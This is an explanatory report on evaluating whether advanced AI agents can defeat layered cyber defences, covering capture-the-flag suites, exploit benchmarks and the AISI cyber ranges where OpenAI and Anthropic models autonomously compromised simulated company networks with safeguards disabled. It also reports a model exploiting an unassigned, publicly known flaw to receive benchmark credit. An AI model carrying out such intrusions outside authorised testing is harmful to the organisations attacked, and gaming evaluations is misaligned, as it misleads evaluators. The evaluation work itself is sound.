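# Evaluating whether advanced AI can defeat layered cyber and physical security defences

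## What layered defences are and what a test of them has to measure

Layered defence, or defence in depth, means protecting something with several safeguards in sequence, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The idea began as a military tactic, and organisations now use it to protect both their computer networks and their buildings. Governments and AI developers have started to test whether AI systems can get through such defences. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same month by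 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

What a result like that means for a hospital or power company depends on which defences the test network had and whether anybody was trying to stop the attack.

### What the defences consist of

The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, defines the strategy as combining people, technology and operations into barriers across many layers of an organisation. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of definitions, includes one from the Philippines under which the measures can be physical, technical or concerned with personnel.

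The measures in a layered defence do four jobs. Prevention keeps the intruder out, with measures such as a locked door, a password, or a software update that closes a known flaw. Detection means noticing that someone has got in, through alarms and cameras in a building or software that monitors computers for odd behaviour. Delay slows the intruder down, for example with a safe inside a locked room or a network split into parts that each need a separate login. Response is what the defenders do next, such as sending guards to the room or disconnecting the affected machine.

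These jobs depend on one another. A wall with no guard behind it delays an intruder but does not stop one, and a camera that nobody watches only provides evidence for a later investigation. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* similarly describes layers as a way to slow an attack so that defenders can detect it and react. For the same reason, engineers who protect physical sites compare how long an intruder needs with how long the guards need to respond.

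Two American exercises show that organisations that fail to keep an attacker out can still differ widely in how well they detect and respond to the attack. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, which are groups of specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the red team used nearly identical methods against a water utility and an organisation in the government services sector. The utility's security team isolated machines within minutes, while the other organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). eWeek's *CISA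 Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the second organisation had received alerts from its security tools but largely let the attack continue.

The red team gained full control of both networks, but at the utility it did so only because testing continued from inside the network after the defenders had stopped the first intrusion. Recording only the final outcome would have given the two organisations the same score. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, lists the obstacles that CISA found. Several are as much organisational as technical: teams that work in isolation, too many different systems, and poor visibility of activity in cloud services.

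### Why layers fail together

Organisations use layers because any single safeguard will sometimes fail. In a study of how AI developers can protect their models from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) gives redundancy as the reason for using layers. The title of CISA's (2024) findings from a test of a federal agency includes the phrase "the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth". The psychologist James Reason compared such defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that shift about, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

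In practice, layers share weaknesses, so a single failure can defeat several of them. If they failed independently, an attacker's chance of passing them all would be the product of the separate chances, and each added layer would reduce it. But two security products may contain the same faulty component. An administrator may use one password for both the mail system and the backups. One employee may approve a bad setting that weakens a barrier and also silences the alarm behind it. In the two CISA exercises, full control meant control of the domain, the central system that manages who may log in to what, and many other protections rely on it.

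For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate how feasible various kinds of attack are for attackers of different strength. The specialists rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and deceiving staff. The report attributes the success of these attacks mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side, and adds that a real campaign will typically combine digital, physical and human methods. So an organisation with excellent network security can still lose its secrets through a bribed employee. RAND advised in 2024 that defences need variety because strength against one category of attack gives no protection from the others.

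### The stages of an intrusion

In most intrusions, the attacker gains some access, extends it to more machines, accounts or rooms, and then reaches the goal, such as stealing data or interrupting a process. Testers divide attacks into more stages than this. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) scores models by how far they advance through seven stages. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks on which someone can safely attempt a whole attack), has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

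A test need not start at the first stage. In a test with assumed compromise, the attacker begins with some access inside the network, as if an employee had already let them in. CISA did this at the water utility after the defenders threw its red team out. If it had stopped then, it would have learned nothing about the inner layers. Booz Allen runs its test both with and without giving the attacker login details. The drawback of starting inside is that a success doesn't show how often the attacker would have gained that first access unaided.

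### The AI attacker in a test

The attacker in these tests is an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that can plan and act over many steps without a person directing each one. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to try next. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on Zero Energy, the network that the two OpenAI models took over, the agents received only an objective. They designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

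Testers limit how long an agent can work by setting a token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a piece of a word, and RAND estimates that four tokens make about three words. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, per attempt on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a failure at that limit may only mean that the model ran out of budget. Budgets of this size are inexpensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

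AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards disabled, meaning without the refusals and filters that limit a model's help with attacks in public use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky. Disabling these protections lets a tester measure the model's ability separately from its refusals. The result is relevant if someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards, but it probably overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the public version.

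### Four questions that need different tests

Accounts of AI and layered defences often run together four questions:

1. Can the AI carry out a single step, such as finding a flaw in one program?
2. Can it chain the steps into a whole intrusion?
3. Can it do so against active defenders, people or systems that watch for an intrusion and respond while it is under way?
4. Would a real attacker succeed more often with the AI than without it?

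Success at single attack steps is weak evidence that a model can chain them, and success at chaining them is weak evidence that it can defeat active defenders. AISI's April 2026 results for Mythos Preview show the first gap. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which it had to retrieve a hidden string from a test system. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, it finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Chaining steps is harder than doing them separately because the agent also has to keep track of what it has learned, choose among many possible moves and recover from dead ends. The evaluation doesn't show how the model would perform against active defenders, because the range had none and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

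The security testing company Irregular scores some of these abilities separately. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If this gap between attack and evasion holds more widely, tests on networks without defenders overstate how well the AI would do against defended ones. That is uncertain, because the evasion tasks are also individual tasks, and an attacker who works fast enough may have little need to hide.

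A hardened target is a system that follows good security practice, rather than one deliberately left weak or given a planted flaw. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model beat Zero Energy, which had strong controls and no planted route, in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets were different and no common standard defines how well defended a hardened target must be. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to incidents, so AISI's result is strong evidence that the model can chain steps together, but much weaker evidence that it can get past a team that fights back. The definition matters because OpenAI's safety rules place a model at the Critical level, above High, if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened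 targets when given only a general goal.

The question about real attackers is how much more they can achieve with AI than without it, which is called uplift. Testing an agent on its own cannot answer this, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The agent's score could overstate or understate uplift. A team of experts who could have got in without AI might gain little from it, while a person who steers the agent past a dead end might get further than either would alone. AISI expects that human steering could improve the results.

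### A scale of attackers

Uplift and the value of a defence both depend on who the attacker is. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill in security | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
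| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months, up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
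| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. RAND pairs every level with a set of protections intended to stop it, but is less confident in the protections for higher levels. It says that protections at the first level can "likely" stop amateurs, but that an organisation could only "plausibly" claim to stop most OC5 operations. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study also agreed much more about what the three weaker levels can do than about the two stronger ones. RAND's feasibility ratings describe a single operation, so when many attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

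AI agents don't fit this scale well. In RAND's definitions, skill rises together with staff, time and money, but a capable agent can supply skill with less of the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would fit comfortably within an OC1 budget, although the work showed more than amateur skill. This doesn't mean any amateur could now repeat it, because AISI's agents began with a connection to the network and had no safeguards to get round.

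### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers use several methods to answer the four questions. Capture-the-flag tasks and other single-skill tests cover individual steps of an attack, while cyber ranges cover whole chains of steps, in a few cases with defenders who respond. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who work with AI to people who work without it. Incidents and authorised tests on real systems provide messier evidence. In one authorised test, AISI used several models to attack its own systems and found a weakness that took five chained steps to exploit. Live experiments could hurt people at power stations, water plants and guarded buildings, so much of the evidence there comes from engineering analysis of how the site would behave under attack.

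## Tests of single attack skills

The simplest test of an AI attacker gives it one problem from one stage of an attack. Testers can repeat such a test easily and usually let a program check the answer, so single-skill tests have a longer record of scores than any other kind. The best models now get full or nearly full marks on many of them.

### How a capture-the-flag task works

To build a capture-the-flag task, a security specialist sets up a small system with a deliberate weakness, such as a website that mishandles what visitors type into it. The specialist then hides a string of text, the flag, where only someone who has exploited the weakness should be able to read it. The agent receives a description of the task, some tools and a connection to the system, and passes if it submits the right string. Nobody has to read the agent's work to score it, but an agent that came within one command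 of the flag scores the same as one that made no progress.

Designers usually grade difficulty by the kind of person who could solve the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a suite of 96 tasks at four levels. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time:

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
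| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

This set has only eight expert tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level. The grades also describe difficulty for people, and some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI models, and vice versa.

Scores depend heavily on how a test counts repeated attempts. AISI reports the average success rate over several attempts. OpenAI's in-house capture-the-flag test counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would score 20% by AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's. AISI's method is more relevant to an attacker who gets one try before the defenders notice, and OpenAI's to one who can keep trying unobserved.

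### Scores on capture-the-flag suites

Cybench, one of the most widely used public suites, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the increase in the second half of 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* described Claude Mythos Preview as having essentially saturated Cybench, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

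Part of the rise could come from contamination, because competition tasks and their solutions are public and a model may have read them during training. Irregular therefore keeps a set of tasks private. On the hardest of these, the models it tested scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Since this jump came at about the same time as the one on Cybench, it is good evidence that most of the Cybench improvement did not come from contamination.

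*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing and new tests into a much larger collection of more than 10,000 items. They fall into five categories: ordinary capture-the-flag tasks, contests in which each side attacks and defends, simulated networks, knowledge questions, and the handling of personal data. Most of the items are multiple-choice questions, which a script can mark.

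The tested models scored about 70% on security knowledge, but only 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests and 22% on tasks involving robots. The software connecting a model to its tools changed results in the attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. These scores are from October 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between knowledge and practice may now be smaller.

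AISI's series of tests shows most clearly how fast models have improved. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview scored 73% in tests where AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

Since then, cheaper models that anyone can download have been catching up. In AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Across its different kinds of test, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A lag of a few months matters for defenders because users can strip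 the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI's newest results for the strongest models, from December, come from its harder simulated networks instead of capture-the-flag tasks.

### Benchmarks of real software flaws

Whoever writes a capture-the-flag task knows that its weakness can be exploited. Real flaws are accidental, and many are of no use to an attacker. They can also be hard to find, because a program may have millions of lines of code. To build a benchmark from real flaws, researchers collect ones that developers have already fixed and rebuild the old version of the software on an isolated machine.

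These benchmarks use similar names for different tasks: finding a flaw, triggering it so that the program misbehaves, and building an exploit that turns the misbehaviour into control over the program. CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, but only requires the model to make the program crash. A crash shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, but not that they could gain anything from it.

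BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing security flaws, based on 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay to outsiders who report such flaws. In the first published results, two commercial coding agents were much better at repair than attack. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Agents that the researchers built were more balanced, exploiting 40% to 67.5% and repairing 45% to 60%. All the agents did better with more information about the flaw. According to task records from the Stanford AIMS Lab, the agents ran on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which are now far behind the best, so these results are a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

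*ExploitGym* is larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, in the core of the Linux operating system, and in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and related browsers. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn that input into an exploit that lets it run its own code on the target, then retrieve a freshly generated flag. A second AI model then judges whether the agent used the intended flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the two-hour limit, but only 157 of them through the flaw it had been told to use. The 157 are the relevant count for researchers who want to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though any of the 226 would serve a real attacker.

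A perfect score on ExploitGym is probably impossible. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws let an attacker run code, even with the standard protections switched off. If that is right, a score of 40% is more than half of the achievable maximum.

### ExploitBench and its ladder of abilities

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) set out to measure how far a model gets when it fails to build a complete exploit. They tested 41 flaws in V8, which they chose because its developers have protected it unusually well, and they left those protections on. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, so it is in the position of an attacker who studies a published security update to attack people who have not yet installed it.

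The benchmark divides the work into 16 abilities in five tiers. An agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain some control inside the sandbox (an area of memory walled off from the rest of the program), get out of the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. Programs check each ability, with no human or AI judge. In the lower tiers, they compare how the faulty and repaired versions behave. In the higher tiers, they set a random secret that the agent can handle correctly only if the exploit works, and they repeat the check three times with memory arranged differently, so a memorised answer fails.

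Lee and Brumley gave each model 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. They did not limit time or spending because that would penalise models whose providers were slow or expensive.

The first results, from May 2026, showed a large gap between models at the hardest stage. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code in nearly every case. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, and it did so on one flaw and only with OpenAI's agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt. A test that counted only triggered flaws would have hidden most of this gap, since Mythos Preview triggered 37 and GPT-5.5 triggered 27.

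The British and American governments soon used the benchmark in a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

### What a perfect score can still tell us

Four months after ExploitBench appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. The score therefore shows that Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not that it would succeed every time.

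OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw in the same software, exploited that one, and received credit. To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the system card give the following results for Astra and its predecessor. Astra's scores are the most recent published on most of these tests.

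| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 older V8 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newly disclosed V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, updated version | Exploit 869 flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program operates without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
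| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those that help contain OpenAI's models | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't directly measure how much Astra had memorised, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes those results as rates of running code, which may count every attempt rather than the best of five. Comparing the two models is more useful. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old version and about seven times as high on the new one. Memory of published exploits can't explain success on flaws that were undisclosed at Astra's training cutoff. During this test, the model also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them.

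A saturated test still has some uses. Astra's perfect score shows that it can at least exploit well-protected browser software when given the flaw and the fix. The test can also show how little reasoning a model needs to reach the same score, as the result at low reasoning effort does. And it can track weaker models as they catch up, which matters most for open-weight ones. But it can no longer show how much better the next leading model is, which is why OpenAI has retired its in-house capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with security flaws.

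Harder tests can still measure improvement. Neither OpenAI model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber, which Irregular runs privately. Another approach is to combine tests of different difficulty, so that the results distinguish among weak models as well as among strong ones. Epoch AI did this with about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so it is much more certain that the model was ahead of the trend than how far ahead it was.

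### Time horizons

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. A time horizon is the time a human needs for the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, so it includes a measure of difficulty. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself may need more or less time than that.

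AISI defines the length of each task in its suite as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, with 2.5 million tokens for each, and uses the success rates to estimate the model's horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

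In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

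The method only works if the model fails often enough on long tasks, and the best models rarely fail them. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5 million token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because no task in the suite is long enough to show where the model's success rate would drop to 80%.

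AISI therefore keeps a token limit even though it knows the results understate what the models can do. The limit is 2.5 million tokens, compared with the 100 million that AISI allows on its simulated networks. Recent models also gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a fixed limit may hide part of the improvement from one model to the next. AISI later found that raising the limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the field appears to move. The horizons are good evidence that ability has been doubling within months, but for the newest models they are closer to a lower bound than an estimate. A doubling time calculated under one token limit also may not hold under another.

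### What single-skill tests leave out

Short tasks with one solution barely test whether a model can chain steps together. In late 2025, Irregular found that models often wrote correct commands but struggled to keep to a plan over thousands of actions. Longer tasks remain harder, though the gap has narrowed. In the September results, Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and 59% on the longer scenarios, up from 27% for its predecessor.

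The agent also doesn't choose its target in these tests. ExploitBench supplies the flaw and its fix, and ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the fault. A real attacker has to pick an organisation, find out what software it runs and decide which weakness is worth the effort. This extra work makes real attacks harder, but the freedom to choose a target makes them easier, because an attacker who cannot break into one company can move on to a less careful one, while a model in a benchmark has to solve the task it is given.

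These scores barely measure whether an agent can avoid detection. ExploitBench lets an agent submit its work for checking as often as it likes and keep credit for everything it has achieved. Attack-and-defence contests are somewhat more realistic because the agent has to protect its own systems while attacking others, but its opponents are doing the same, unlike a security team whose only job is to find the intruder. Most exploitation tests count a problem as solved even if the agent fails four times before succeeding, whereas on a monitored network the first failure might set off an alarm and prevent further attempts.

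## Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine its skills to carry out a whole attack, which single-skill tests barely do. Specialists build a virtual network that resembles a company's, with user accounts, internal services and confidential data, and give an agent a goal to achieve inside it. AISI has published results from several ranges since April 2026. The first were small and weakly defended, while the newest follows many of the security practices that experts recommend to companies.

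### What a range adds to single tasks

On a range, unlike in a capture-the-flag task, the agent must move between many machines, and something it finds on one may only become useful on another several hours later. AISI describes its earlier ranges as networks that experts arranged into sequential attack chains, so the agent must complete each stage to reach the next. The agent starts with access to the network.

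Long runs also depend more on the software around the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from AISI's range The Last Ones, reports that the original tests used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with a common set of security tools. A run of this length produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software summarised earlier material. If a summary omits a detail the agent later needs, the agent has to rediscover it, so a range score partly reflects the quality of these summaries.

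Even a model that is very good at each step will often fail to finish a long attack. If it completes each step with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is *p*^32. That chance is about 3% when *p* is 90%, 52% when *p* is 98%, and 85% when *p* is 99.5%. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because an agent can retry a failed step and an early mistake can spoil several later ones. But the formula helps to explain why a small improvement in the underlying skills can sharply increase the number of completed attacks.

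### How testers measure progress

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that reach the final objective, which is close to what an attacker cares about. But like a capture-the-flag score, it does not measure partial progress. AISI therefore also counts the steps an agent completes, and groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones. Evaluators can use step counts to compare models that are too weak to finish. The steps are not equally hard, though, so a model that completes 20 has not necessarily made twice as much progress as one that completes 10.

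AISI plots the average number of steps against the number of tokens used, and shades the area between the best and worst runs. The curve shows whether a model was still advancing when its budget ran out or had been stuck for a long time, but not why it got stuck. AISI points out that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or may have been unable to keep planning and working over such a long run. Better agent software might solve the planning problem without any change to the model, so a stalled curve is weak evidence that a model will stay stuck.

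The cost of an attack determines who could afford it and how many times they could try it, while the time it takes determines how long the defenders have to notice. Both also reflect factors other than the AI's ability, since cost depends on the provider's prices and time depends partly on how fast the provider's computers run.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided among four separate sections, called subnets. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI left the network weakly defended and planted a route to the database.

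In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI reported that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's ten attempts total about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete runs, and its typical failed attempt got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average.

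Results on the range improved again within weeks. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, but the results show that more than one developer's model could finish the range. Under the simple formula above, going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 would only require the chance of success at each step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%.

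The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. AISI concluded that its estimates can change as much with a later version of an existing model as with a new release. A published score therefore applies only to the version AISI tested, and it can go out of date before the developer announces a new model.

For several older models, AISI had fewer runs above 10 million tokens, so the later parts of their curves are less certain. A run that used the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. This is much less than the cost of the 20 hours AISI thinks an expert would need, but neither model completed the attack within that budget.

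AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks by itself once it had access. This is good evidence about organisations that neglect basic security but much weaker evidence about others, because The Last Ones lacked the defensive software that many companies run and its designers had ensured that an attack could succeed. AISI also said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it began building harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

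### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these new ranges, simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network also went through threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack a system and how, to choose suitable protections. AISI wanted to find out whether models can discover and exploit a path through such a network when nobody has deliberately put one there, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

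The Last Ones had a planted route, so a model that failed had missed it. Zero Energy had no planted route, and AISI could not be sure in advance that anyone could break in, so a failure might have meant only that the network was secure. A success on Zero Energy is more impressive because the model has to find a weakness that the designers did not intend, though nobody knew beforehand how hard any such weakness would be to find.

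AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Attempts that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines cited this run, but the model's median run took almost three times as long.

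GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra mainly because it finished sooner. The median cost divided by the median time was about $11 an hour for the newer model and $10 for the older one. If later models keep getting faster at the same hourly cost, attacks like this will become cheaper and harder to interrupt.

The two Astra models' reliability is as striking as their speed. An attacker whose tool works every time does not have to plan for failure, as they would with a tool that works 3 times in 10. However, all the runs were against the Zero Energy network, so they show that the models could beat it reliably but not how many different company networks they would beat.

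AISI said that both models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses about the network and testing them instead of only applying known techniques. It had not seen this on its ranges before. Much defensive software works by recognising methods that attackers have used before, so it may protect less well against an attacker that can devise new ones. AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

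GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The contrast between Sol's failure on every attempt and Astra's success on every attempt may therefore exaggerate the gap between the models, because a range whose difficulty falls between two models' abilities produces this result even if the models are fairly close. Irregular's longer attack scenarios, on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as Sol, suggest that the improvement was still large. Irregular also reports that Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

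AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. It describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. The two sets of results therefore show rapid progress since April but not its rate.

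### What the Zero Energy test left out

Some news coverage compared the five months people spent on Zero Energy with the five hours the model needed. Thesis9 objects that people spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it. That time doesn't indicate how long a team of human attackers would take to break in, which is the figure needed to compare the model with people.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in a position of assumed compromise. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The error didn't make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones in this respect, because that range also began inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests from outside the network and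 from a foothold inside it.

Zero Energy differs most from a well-run company in having no team that responds to alerts. Without one, AISI could not test whether the models would keep their access after being noticed, or whether they could do serious damage to a live network. This matters because the runs were long. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, while the security team at the water utility in CISA's red team exercise isolated machines within minutes. A team that quick would have had many chances to interrupt the attack if the model had set off an alarm, though a company whose staff ignore alerts overnight would have had far fewer.

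Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which could make the test harder or easier than a real attack. A real company has more places where somebody may have made a mistake, and it has employees whom an attacker can deceive. But it also has far more systems, most of them no use to an attacker, and a model could waste a lot of time searching them. The models also had no internet access during the test, so they could not look anything up or download more tools, as a real attacker normally could.

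AISI ran all three models with their safeguards disabled. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the public release. OpenAI then released the model with tighter limits on riskier kinds of hacking help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The test did not assess how well these measures work.

Despite these limits, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It believes they show what the models can do in this one environment, and that the models can probably do more. That is reasonable as a claim about ability, because both Astra models saturated the range. But the results do not set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, because a defended network could stop even an attacker that always beats Zero Energy.

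### The ranges in between

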